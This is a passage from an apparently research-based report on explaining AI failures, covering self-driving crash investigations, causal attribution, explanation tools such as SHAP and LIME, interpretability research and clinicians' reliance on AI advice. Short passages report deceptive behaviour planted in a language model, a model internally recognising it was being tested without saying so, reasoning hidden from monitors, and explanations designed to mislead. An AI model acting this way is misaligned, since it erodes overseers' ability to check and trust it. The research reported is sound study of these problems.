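The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her a goal either, because she was away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted from her speed that she would cross, if her classification had stayed the same. The NTSB concluded that the design did not account for jaywalking.

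The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when its own limits prevented it from stopping the car in time. Uber had capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which braking could increase at 5 metres per second cubed, so reaching full permitted braking would have taken 1.4 seconds. The system was also designed to wait one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, and it did not alert her when the wait began. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. If permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the system would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

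The car had Volvo's own emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands.

The operator had a clear view of the pedestrian for at least the last 5.6 seconds. Video shows the operator looking down towards the centre console from 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. She had looked there for 34% of the time the car was moving. She told investigators that she had been using the system's tablet, but the tablet had logged no interaction near the time of the crash, and a streaming company's records showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors, along with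 the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

### How much of the failure was opaque?

The switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" presumably came from a learned component, since trained models normally classify objects from sensor data. Neither the timeline nor the later tests explain why that component kept changing its output. The rest of the failure came from rules that anyone could have read before the crash: discard the path when the class changes, assume that unknown objects stand still, wait one second, and do not brake hard if a collision is unavoidable. An engineer who asked what would happen to someone whose classification kept changing could have worked out the danger without examining a neural network. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, but that experience did not reveal the danger in time.

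Two simulations tested parts of this account. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its own emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's past positions when its classification changed and no longer delayed braking. Uber reported that the new version would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is good evidence that the updated system would have handled the same scene better. But Uber had changed several things at once, including how the software classified the woman, so the test cannot show how much the lost path history contributed to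 the crash. Testing one rule change at a time would have been more informative.

The reconstruction depended on unusually complete records. Uber supplied the system's classifications, predicted paths and planned actions, and played back the sensor data at the investigators' request. The investigators also had video of the road and the operator, and checked the car's speed and movement against Volvo's separate recorders. Video of the road alone would have shown that the car failed to brake, but not that it had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact.

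### Two Ford crashes with different records

Investigators do not always get such records. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on certain highways while the driver is responsible for watching the road.

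In the San Antonio crash, the module that should have stored the forward sensors' detections recorded nothing. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power might be the reason. Data from other modules showed that the car did not request emergency braking, so investigators could infer that it had not recognised the hazard. But they could not tell whether the system had given too little weight to one sensor's detection of the stopped car or every sensor had missed it, and these faults would need different repairs.

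The same module worked in Philadelphia. It reported no vehicle ahead until 0.4 seconds before impact, when it registered a stationary one 15 metres away with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. Emergency braking required a 5. This places the failure in detection, an earlier stage than at Tempe, but doesn't explain why detection came so late. The NTSB judged that Ford's collision avoidance probably couldn't handle stationary vehicles at night and at highway speed.

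The San Antonio data contain a second wrong output. In the last five seconds the driver looked at the road ahead for at most 0.4 seconds, yet the driver-monitoring system rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence. As at Tempe, a simple rule had created a dangerous gap, because even a brief glance at the road reset the timer for distraction alerts. The NTSB criticised this design.

US rules require carmakers to store some data from the airbag system's recorder, such as speed and braking, but not what a partial automation system detected or decided. The NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) require records of the automation system's status, alerts and faults. This would help investigations like the one in San Antonio more than a more readable model would, because even a readable model's output is hard to explain without its inputs.

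### When a repair fails

People can test an explanation for a failure by fixing the supposed cause and checking whether the failure happens again. In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, notified NHTSA of a software recall after its cars had passed school buses that were stopped for children. On 12 January 2026 one of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and its software prompted a remote worker to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The software had stopped the car correctly, and it drove on because of a human error. Preliminary findings from March 2026 do not establish the cause, but improving only the car's recognition of buses would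 not have prevented the worker's answer.

Chen (2026) reported in November, in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, that NHTSA has since begun to examine whether the recall worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the new software was fully in place. These incidents show that the repair left at least one cause in place, but it may still have had some effect, since the number of trips and the attention to such incidents may both have grown.

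### What counts as the cause of one event?

The Tempe investigation found several failures without which the woman might have lived. Philosophers and computer scientists use the term "actual causality" when they study what caused a particular past event like this one, rather than what generally causes crashes. Such questions belong to the third level of Pearl's hierarchy because the answers depend on what would have happened otherwise.

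The simplest test is "but for": A caused B if both happened and B would not have happened without A. It fails when there is a backup cause. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, use two standard examples. In one, two arsonists each drop a lit match in a forest, and either match would have been enough to start the fire. Write $M_1$ and $M_2$ for the matches and $F$ for the fire, with 1 for "happened" and 0 for "did not happen":

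$$F = M_1 \text{ or } M_2$$

Setting either $M_1$ or $M_2$ alone to 0 leaves $F$ at 1. The but-for test would therefore count neither match as a cause, and changing one input at a time would miss both for the same reason. Actual causality allows an investigator to change several variables together. Removing both matches prevents the fire, and neither can be left out of that set, so each match counts as a cause. Each arsonist's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set, or 1/2.

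In the other example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Here the model needs variables for the hits as well as for the throws:

$$\text{Suzy hits} = \text{Suzy throws}$$
$$\text{Billy hits} = \text{Billy throws and not (Suzy hits)}$$
$$\text{Bottle breaks} = \text{Suzy hits or Billy hits}$$

If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw again fails the but-for test. The theory, however, lets an investigator hold other variables at the values they actually had. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so the investigator can hold "Billy hits" at 0. Removing Suzy's throw then leaves the bottle whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle still breaks without it whenever Suzy's rock hits.

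This answer depends on which equations are used. If someone leaves out the hits and writes only "bottle breaks = Suzy throws or Billy throws", the equation has the same form as the one for the fire, and Billy becomes as responsible as Suzy. A record of who threw and whether the bottle broke would fit both models. To choose the right one, people need to know the order of events, which the second-by-second log provided at Tempe.

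The Tempe crash is more like the reverse of the arson case. An attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and Volvo's braking would probably have prevented it. Since either safeguard might have been enough, the crash needed both to fail. Each failure passes the but-for test and would have a degree of responsibility of 1. Calling the operator's inattention the probable cause and Uber's practices contributing factors therefore requires a judgement, beyond the counterfactuals, about what people and companies ought to do.

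### Simulated crashes with a neural controller

Elimelech and colleagues applied these ideas to a simulated car that a neural network steers around obstacles on a track. They treated the network as a black box and asked which obstacles had caused a given crash. Their "sufficient explanation" is a smallest set of obstacles that produces the same crash when all the others are removed. "The same crash" means the car hits the same obstacle, because removing one obstacle can make the car crash somewhere else. They also excluded obstacles that the car's sensor had not yet observed, since those could not have influenced its steering.

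In 32 crashes on tracks with 6 to 15 obstacles, the smallest explanations typically contained only two or three obstacles. Finding them by exhaustive search takes many simulations, because $n$ obstacles have $2^n$ subsets and each subset needs a new simulation. A sampling method removes random groups of obstacles to estimate each one's responsibility for the crash, then searches the most responsible ones first. With 200 trial runs for the estimates, the median total at 15 obstacles was 399 simulations, compared with 1,152 for the exhaustive search. At 6 obstacles, the exhaustive search took only 64 simulations and the sampling method took 237, so sampling saves simulations only in complicated scenes.

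Engineers can know how to reproduce a crash without knowing how to prevent it. In an example from *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026), a car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, but removing obstacle 3 does not prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing 1 and 3 together does prevent it, even though those two alone would not cause it. The paper calls this pair a "necessary explanation", meaning a smallest set of obstacles whose removal changes the outcome. Engineers need sufficient explanations, such as obstacles 3, 5 and 6, to produce more examples of a rare failure, and necessary explanations to avoid it.

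The team tested the second idea on 1,500 crashes in two driving simulators. The guided search needed fewer runs on average than the exhaustive one in every setting, with savings ranging from about 5% to about 75%. They also used necessary explanations to look for a small change to each scene that would avoid the crash. In the simpler simulator, both this method and random changes succeeded every time, but the explanations led to smaller changes. In the more demanding simulator, the method also succeeded more often than random search and an earlier method, though it sometimes failed.

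These explanations identify obstacles but not what in the network made it steer towards one of them, so they only narrow the search for a fault. They also rely on a simple causal model in which each obstacle is either present or absent and can be removed without affecting the others. On a real road, removing a parked van would change how other drivers and pedestrians behave. In the model, the track's shape stays fixed, nothing happens at random, and a person decides which crashes count as the same.

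The method also needs a simulator that can rerun the whole event. A hospital can rerun its model on P's blood tests as often as it likes, so it could use this method to find which results were enough to produce the prediction. But because it cannot rerun P's illness without the antibiotic, working out what would have happened requires a causal model of the disease and the treatment, and a record that P received the drug.

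## Do explanation tools show the model's real reasons?

People who need a reason for a model's output usually run a ready-made tool on the finished model. The four best-known kinds are saliency maps, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. All of them give post hoc explanations, so their fidelity, meaning how closely they match what the model computes, is an open question in each case. It is easiest to check on a model whose formula is known, such as the second of the two small networks that classified the invented patients:

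$$f_2=2\max(0,\,x-2.5)+\max(0,\,y-4.5)-1$$

For patient P, with blood test results of $x=3.4$ and $y=2$, this simplifies to $2x-6$. The network predicts death because $x$ is above 3, and $y$ would matter only above 4.5. A faithful explanation tool should report something like this.

### How the four tools work

A saliency map shows how sensitive the output is to each input. In the simplest version, a program calculates how fast the score changes as each input changes. For an image, it displays these rates as a heat map over the pixels. For P, the rates are 2 for $x$ and 0 for $y$, which correctly describe how the score responds to small changes.

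The rates can differ sharply between similar patients. In the other small network, $f_1$, a patient with $x=3.4$ and $y=2.39$ has rates of 0 and 2, but at $y=2.41$ the rates are 1 and 1. Both patients score about −0.2, so the network predicts survival for both, yet a doctor would see two very different explanations. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) attributes this kind of instability to approximating a complex function with a simpler one. Approximation can't be the only cause, because these rates are exact and change where the network switches formulas, at $y=2.4$.

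LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, covers a wider area around the case. It generates made-up cases $z_k$ near the real one, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model $L$, normally a linear one, to the outputs by minimising

$$\sum_k \pi(z_k)\,\bigl(f(z_k)-L(z_k)\bigr)^2$$

The weight $\pi$ falls with distance from the real case, and the standard version of LIME adds a penalty for large coefficients. The coefficients of $L$ are the explanation. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any type of model, including one whose internals are secret.

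Someone has to choose what counts as near P, and the choice changes LIME's coefficients. If the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 and there is no penalty, the coefficients under $f_2$ are about 2.0 for $x$ and 0 for $y$. With a standard deviation of 3, they are 1.24 and 0.20, because many of the made-up cases now have $x$ below 2.5, where $x$ has no effect, or $y$ above 4.5, where $y$ does have an effect.

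A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case that would have received a different output. For P, the nearest such case is a patient with the same $y$ and an $x$ just below 3, for whom the network predicts survival. This is exactly true of the network, but it doesn't show what the network would predict if anything else changed too.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a model's output among its features, using a rule from game theory for sharing a group's winnings among its members. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of death from two yes/no features, confusion and low blood pressure. Its output is 0 for a patient with neither, 0.1 for confusion alone, 0.3 for low blood pressure alone and 0.8 for both. For a patient with both, SHAP divides the 0.8 between the two features.

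The answer depends on which feature comes first. Starting from neither, confusion adds 0.1 and low blood pressure then adds 0.7. In the opposite order, low blood pressure adds 0.3 and confusion adds 0.5. The Shapley value is the average over the orders:

$$\text{confusion}=\frac{0.1+0.5}{2}=0.3\qquad \text{low blood pressure}=\frac{0.7+0.3}{2}=0.5$$

The two shares add up to 0.8. For $d$ features, the value of feature $j$ is

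$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

where $S$ runs over every set of features that leaves out $j$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ take the patient's values. A model with 66 features, like the second version of Epic's sepsis model, has about $7\times10^{19}$ sets of features, so software has to sample them or use shortcuts that suit particular models, such as decision trees.

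SHAP's weak point is how it handles the features outside $S$. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills in a value from a baseline. The calculation above used a patient with neither problem as the baseline. Suppose the hospital instead uses a typical patient on a dementia ward, who is confused but has normal blood pressure. Replacing the baseline's value for confusion with the patient's now changes nothing, because both are "yes". The model outputs 0.1 for the baseline, 0.1 after adding only the patient's confusion, 0.8 after adding only the low blood pressure, and 0.8 after adding both. Confusion therefore gets a share of 0 and low blood pressure gets 0.7.

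In practice, SHAP averages over a set of background patients. If half of them have neither problem and half are confused with normal blood pressure, the shares are 0.15 and 0.6. All three calculations have the same model, patient and output, and differ only in the comparison. A bar chart of SHAP values doesn't necessarily show which comparison the software made.

### One patient, five explanations

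Here are the tools' results for P under $f_2$, with SHAP run on two different backgrounds:

| Tool | $x$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency (rate of change at P) | 2 | 0 |
| LIME, wide neighbourhood | 1.24 | 0.20 |
| SHAP, background of all six patients | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| SHAP, background of the three survivors | 1.8 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | lower to just under 3 | no change |

The arithmetic in the third row is right, though the row looks like a mistake. P's score is 0.8 and the six patients' average is 0.92, so SHAP splits a difference of −0.12 between $x$ and $y$. P's $x$ contributes slightly less than the average patient's does. P's $y$ contributes nothing, whereas patient F's contributes 0.5, which raises the average by 0.08. A doctor who saw only this row would conclude that both results lowered P's score and that $y$ mattered more, even though $x$ alone was enough to make the network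 predict death.

This is also an easy case for SHAP, because $f_2$ is the sum of a term for $x$ and a term for $y$, with no interaction between them. Larger models are rarely so simple. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, note that different explanation methods routinely disagree about which features drive a prediction. Some of that disagreement is presumably like the table, where each tool correctly measures something different. But someone with a real black box has no formula to check the explanations against, and may pick the one that looks most sensible. Suppliers can also take advantage of this by designing models whose explanations mislead.

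### Rudin's objections

Cynthia Rudin's paper against explaining black boxes is mainly about explanations that are models built to imitate the black box. She argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box perfectly, a hospital could use the explanation and throw the black box away. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin concludes that people can then trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

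The argument works well against an imitation of the whole model, but less well against a narrower statement about one case. "The network would predict survival if $x$ were below 3 and $y$ stayed at 2" can be exactly true even though it couldn't replace the network, so an explanation can be incomplete without being false. Staff using an imitation can also run both models on their patient to see whether this is one of the 10% of cases where the two disagree.

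A model that imitates another model's outputs may use different features, so it may not show the original model's real reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to score how likely someone is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

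A small invented case shows how this can happen. A program gives 8 points to anyone under 25 and 2 points to everyone else. It has no information about which group people belong to. An analyst then fits the best linear model of the scores, using age and group:

| Group | Age | Program's score | Linear model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 30 | 2 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 30 | 2 | 2.9 |
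| 2 | 60 | 2 | 1.1 |

The linear model adds 1.8 points for belonging to group 1, so it scores the two 30-year-olds 1.8 points apart even though their real scores are the same. A straight line in age cannot follow the sudden drop at 25, and because the only person under 25 is in group 1, group membership makes up part of the difference.

This objection doesn't show that COMPAS ignores race or is fair. Rudin says only that COMPAS might not use race, and outsiders can't check because it is secret. In the invented case, Group 1 also has a higher average score (5 against 2), which might be unfair even though group is not an input to the program. ProPublica separately compared how often the scores were wrong for black and white defendants, and that comparison doesn't depend on the linear model. Rudin's objection undermines the inference from "our imitation uses race" to "the original uses race".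 She suggests calling such imitations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

An explanation also gives people a second model to troubleshoot. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and typing errors seem to be common. If staff mistyped 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one error. For those forms, even a perfectly faithful explanation would describe how the model scored incorrect information about the defendant.

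### Maps that barely depend on the network

Rudin objects to saliency maps for a different reason. A map can show which part of a photograph affected the output, but not how. She reproduces two maps for a photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute, and they look essentially the same. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't find out that the maps for wrong labels would look similar.

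One reason she gives is that saliency maps tend to highlight edges, and a photograph's edges are the same whichever label someone asks about. They are also the same whatever the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects its reasons should change beyond recognition.

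Plain rates of change did respond to the randomisation, but some popular refinements, such as guided backpropagation, produced maps that hardly changed when the higher layers were random. Those maps had looked convincing because they outlined the object, which a simple edge detector would also have done. A radiologist shown a neat outline of a lung lesion could not have told whether the network had based its diagnosis on the lesion.

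Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model's weights, not that it identifies the pixels that decided the case. Checking that still takes an experiment like the one in which DeGrave and colleagues swapped X-ray markers.

### How much of the model does an explanation carry?

Selbæk and Hammer propose a way to measure this for models that use tables of features. If an explanation describes how features affect the output, the explanation alone should be enough to rebuild the model's outputs. For SHAP, they calculate the values for many training cases and draw one curve per feature, showing the average SHAP value at each level of that feature. To predict the output for a new case, they add up the values from each feature's curve. They fit nothing except the overall level, so a good result has to come from the explanation.

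The test covered 13 real data sets and four types of model, including neural networks and SVMs with a Gaussian kernel. The table gives averages over the model types. $R^2$ measures how well the rebuilt outputs match the black box's outputs, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The AUC measures how well the rebuilt outputs predict the real outcome, on the eight data sets with a yes/no outcome. Partial dependence, another explanation method, plots the average output when every case is given the same value of one feature.

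| Predictor | $R^2$ against the black box | AUC for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box models | 1 | 0.917 |
| Curves fitted directly to the outcome | – | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.80 | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.70 | 0.890 |
| Linear model | – | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.54 | 0.845 |

The AUC column gives the strongest evidence in favor of explanation tools. A predictor built only from SHAP curves comes within 0.022 of the black boxes, which is hard to reconcile with the view that explanations are uninformative. In a control test, Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each SHAP curve and $R^2$ fell from 0.80 to −0.42, so the result depends on what the curves contain.

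But an ordinary linear model reaches 0.883 without using any explanations. Most of the outcome on these data sets is easy to predict, so a tool can predict it well without closely matching the black box. The $R^2$ column is a better test of fidelity. By that measure, SHAP misses about a fifth of the variation in the models' outputs, and LIME misses almost half. Part of LIME's loss comes from its penalty, which shrinks the coefficients. Rescaling its curves raises its $R^2$ from 0.54 to 0.76.

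Some of the loss is unavoidable for any explanation that gives each feature its own curve. If one drug is dangerous only in combination with another, separate curves for the two drugs can't show it. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best possible additive summary and misses only the interactions between features. They point out that explaining a complex model this way loses the same information as fitting an additive model in the first place, although the complex model can still use the interactions to predict.

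The test also uses averages, so a SHAP curve that is accurate across thousands of patients can mislead about one of them. Choosing a different metric for explanations is risky, because two established metrics that rate simpler explanations higher also rated deliberately damaged explanations above intact ones.

### Explanations with instructions

Even an accurate explanation can mislead if people read more into it than it contains. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. A bank's model rejects her loan application, and she receives a counterfactual explanation with the advice to raise her balance to $14,000. She decides to earn $5,000 more a year, save it, and apply again at 34.

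Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would be at least as good as exactly $14,000, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and earns more. The explanation doesn't guarantee either, because it describes only a single point on the other side of the model's boundary. A complicated boundary can curve back, so that a slightly older applicant with the same balance is rejected again. She can't tell whether the bank's boundary does this. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is uninformative, in a precise mathematical sense, if the advice fails both for people slightly different from her and for slight deviations from the recommended point.

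Doctors can misread SHAP in a similar way. In a heart disease example, SHAP values for age rise with age in a plot of one patient and the 50 most similar patients. A doctor would naturally infer that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. But when Günther and colleagues varied the patient's age in the model and kept everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell as age increased. The plot shows only age's own contribution to the prediction, and changing the age can also change the contributions of other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

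The small network $f_1$ has the same problem. With all six patients as the background, SHAP gives $x$ a share of −0.47 in P's score. But as long as $y$ stays at 2, no change in $x$ alters that score.

Their remedy is an "explanation card", which the supplier of the explanation must fill in. The card for a decision tree trained on German credit data contains advice for an applicant to save at least 100 marks. The advice holds as long as the savings stay above 100 marks and the applicant does not open a checking account, but a change of job or in the number of dependants could reverse the decision. The card for SHAP shows how far the prediction can actually move when age changes. If that range is too wide, the doctor can see that the SHAP plot does not describe the model's behaviour.

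This is a good answer to the problem of misreading, because the supplier can run the model on thousands of variations and the applicant cannot. It also weakens Leonelli's complaint that people who challenge a post hoc explanation are only challenging an approximation. The conditions on the German card are facts about the model itself, so an applicant who met them and was still rejected could point to a specific error. However, a card cannot simplify a complicated model, and for some patients it can report only that the explanation is of no use. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand the cards, and even explanations that people understand may not improve decisions.

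### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also try to work out what a neural network's hidden units do, which is called mechanistic interpretability. They record the units' values, called activations, on many inputs and form a hypothesis about what a unit or group of units represents. Then they change those values and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Unlike LIME, this could in principle reveal the steps between input and output.

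The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) reports substantial progress in the field. Researchers can extract features that people recognise, trace the "circuits" of units behind some tasks, and edit individual facts in a language model. In one case, they planted deceptive behaviour in a language model and detected it from the activations, although standard tests of the model's outputs had missed it.

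The methods still leave many behaviours unexplained, often work less well on unfamiliar inputs, and can require too much computation to apply in detail to the largest models. The survey also concludes that the idea that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is "largely untested".

Individual units often seem to respond to unrelated things, so researchers commonly train a simpler stand-in network that re-expresses the activations as a small number of active features, and study that instead. This raises a problem very like Rudin's. Barez and colleagues warn that the stand-in can reproduce the original's behaviour through a different computation, just as the two small networks classify all six patients correctly using different formulas. The original may therefore contain a dangerous mechanism even if researchers find no trace of one in the stand-in.

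A newer approach translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a description, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both when the reconstruction is accurate. When the AI company Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Training does not directly reward a description for being true, so the team used independent methods to check its findings.

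Anthropic's priorities show how far off a complete account is. Its interpretability team long aimed to fully understand how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December, Lindsey (2026) says the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved. One reason is that this work has become more urgent, as newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their outputs less useful for monitoring. Another is that full explanations have proved hard to get, while translating activations into text has worked well enough for Anthropic to base monitors on it, though not well enough to make those monitors the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team described a similar turn away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier in *A Pragmatic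 Vision for Interpretability*.

While some in the field have become more modest, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence that networks are tangled. Cammarata made some ordinary improvements to the design of an early image classifier whose last layer had almost no units that people could interpret, keeping its size and training data the same. Afterward, 99–100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. From a preliminary look at a large language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its units have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately.

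Reactions have been mixed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. The 90% and 0.01% figures may conflict less than they seem to, because Cammarata's percentages are about knowing what a unit responds to, which is much less than knowing how millions of units combined to produce one output.

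It is also unclear how much of this carries over to hospitals. Researchers developed most of the current methods on transformers, the type of network behind language models, but the networks that read X-rays are often convolutional. The study of circuits began with convolutional networks, but Barez and colleagues find that large-scale studies of modern ones remain limited. For now, radiologists have no tool of this kind that could show why a model classified a particular scan as healthy.

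### A faithful account of the wrong thing

Even if all these problems were solved and a tool reported exactly what a model computes, the report would not show whether changing an input would change the outcome. The one-line formula for $f_2$ already gives its exact computation. It shows that $f_2$ would have classified P as a survivor if $x$ had been below 3, but not whether a drug that lowered $x$ would have kept P alive. If $x$ measures damage that the disease has already done, the drug would change only the prediction.

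The same gap could affect the bank's applicant. She could borrow $10,000 from a relative, pay it into her account and get her loan, as the counterfactual explanation indicated, without becoming any more likely to repay it. Günther and colleagues make this point about their heart disease example in a footnote, calling it a common misinterpretation to read SHAP values as facts about real-world causes. The doctor in that example wants to know whether to trust the prediction, not what causes heart disease.

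The pneumonia project's data included no information about intensive care, so even a perfect explanation of its neural network could have shown only that asthma lowered the predicted risk, not why the patients with asthma survived.

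## Do people decide well with outputs they cannot check?

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient can safely go home, but a model puts the patient's risk of death at 40% and gives no reason. She could err by following a wrong output or by overriding a right one. She can avoid the first mistake by always overriding the model and the second by never overriding it, but to avoid both she has to know when the model is wrong. A judge who wants to release a defendant with a high risk score is in the same position.

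Say the model is right about 90 of 100 patients and the doctor about 80, and their errors are independent:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 72 | 8 |
| Doctor wrong | 18 | 2 |

She and the model disagree about 26 patients. She would get 90 decisions right if she always followed the model, and 98 if she always picked the right side when they disagreed. Tossing a coin for each disagreement would give 85, so her check can make the results worse than the model's alone.

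*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured how well 46 physicians chose between their own answers and a language model's. They switched to the model's answer in 64.3% of cases where only the model was right, and kept their own in 64.6% of cases where only they were right. At those rates, the invented doctor would get about 89 decisions right, much better than working alone but slightly worse than always following the model. The real physicians' accuracy also improved, from 70.8% to 82.6%.

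### Following a wrong output

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely three diagnoses were. They judged two cases without a model, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. A random half also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. Accuracy without a model was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

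| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions did about four times as much harm as the standard ones did good. On these figures, a model without explanations would still help on balance if fewer than about one in five of its predictions were biased. Explanations did not significantly reduce the harm, but the confidence interval runs from a 2.7-point increase in harm to a 7.2-point reduction, so the study can't rule out a useful effect.

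Experience gives doctors some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found a similar pattern for ear infections. Advice that was 86% accurate improved diagnosis overall. The most experienced doctors reached the highest accuracy, and medical students were the most likely to follow wrong advice.

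People can also fail to notice that a model has stopped working. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. They told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its advice was right 90% of the time in the first ten trials, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Some participants also gave an answer before seeing the advice, and the accuracy of those first answers did not fall significantly, so the sounds had not become harder to judge. Afterwards, only six of the 48 reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, although even in the last block participants overrode its advice more often than not.

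Seeing how patients fare may not correct the mistake either. In Vinas, Blanco and Matute's *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), 105 practising doctors decided whether to give a fictitious drug to 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. In both groups, 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors saw each result immediately, but they still gave the drug to 89% of the first group and 56% of the second, and judged it more effective in the first. Following the labels left the doctors with little evidence that the labels were wrong, because treating 89% of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients leaves only about three untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug.

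### Overriding a right one

Doctors sometimes trust models too little. In a dermatology task reported in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), professionals who were wrong adopted correct advice only 10% of the time. Misleading advice still lowered the professionals' accuracy from 51.0% to 43.9%. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which ignoring good advice was more common and more harmful than following bad advice.

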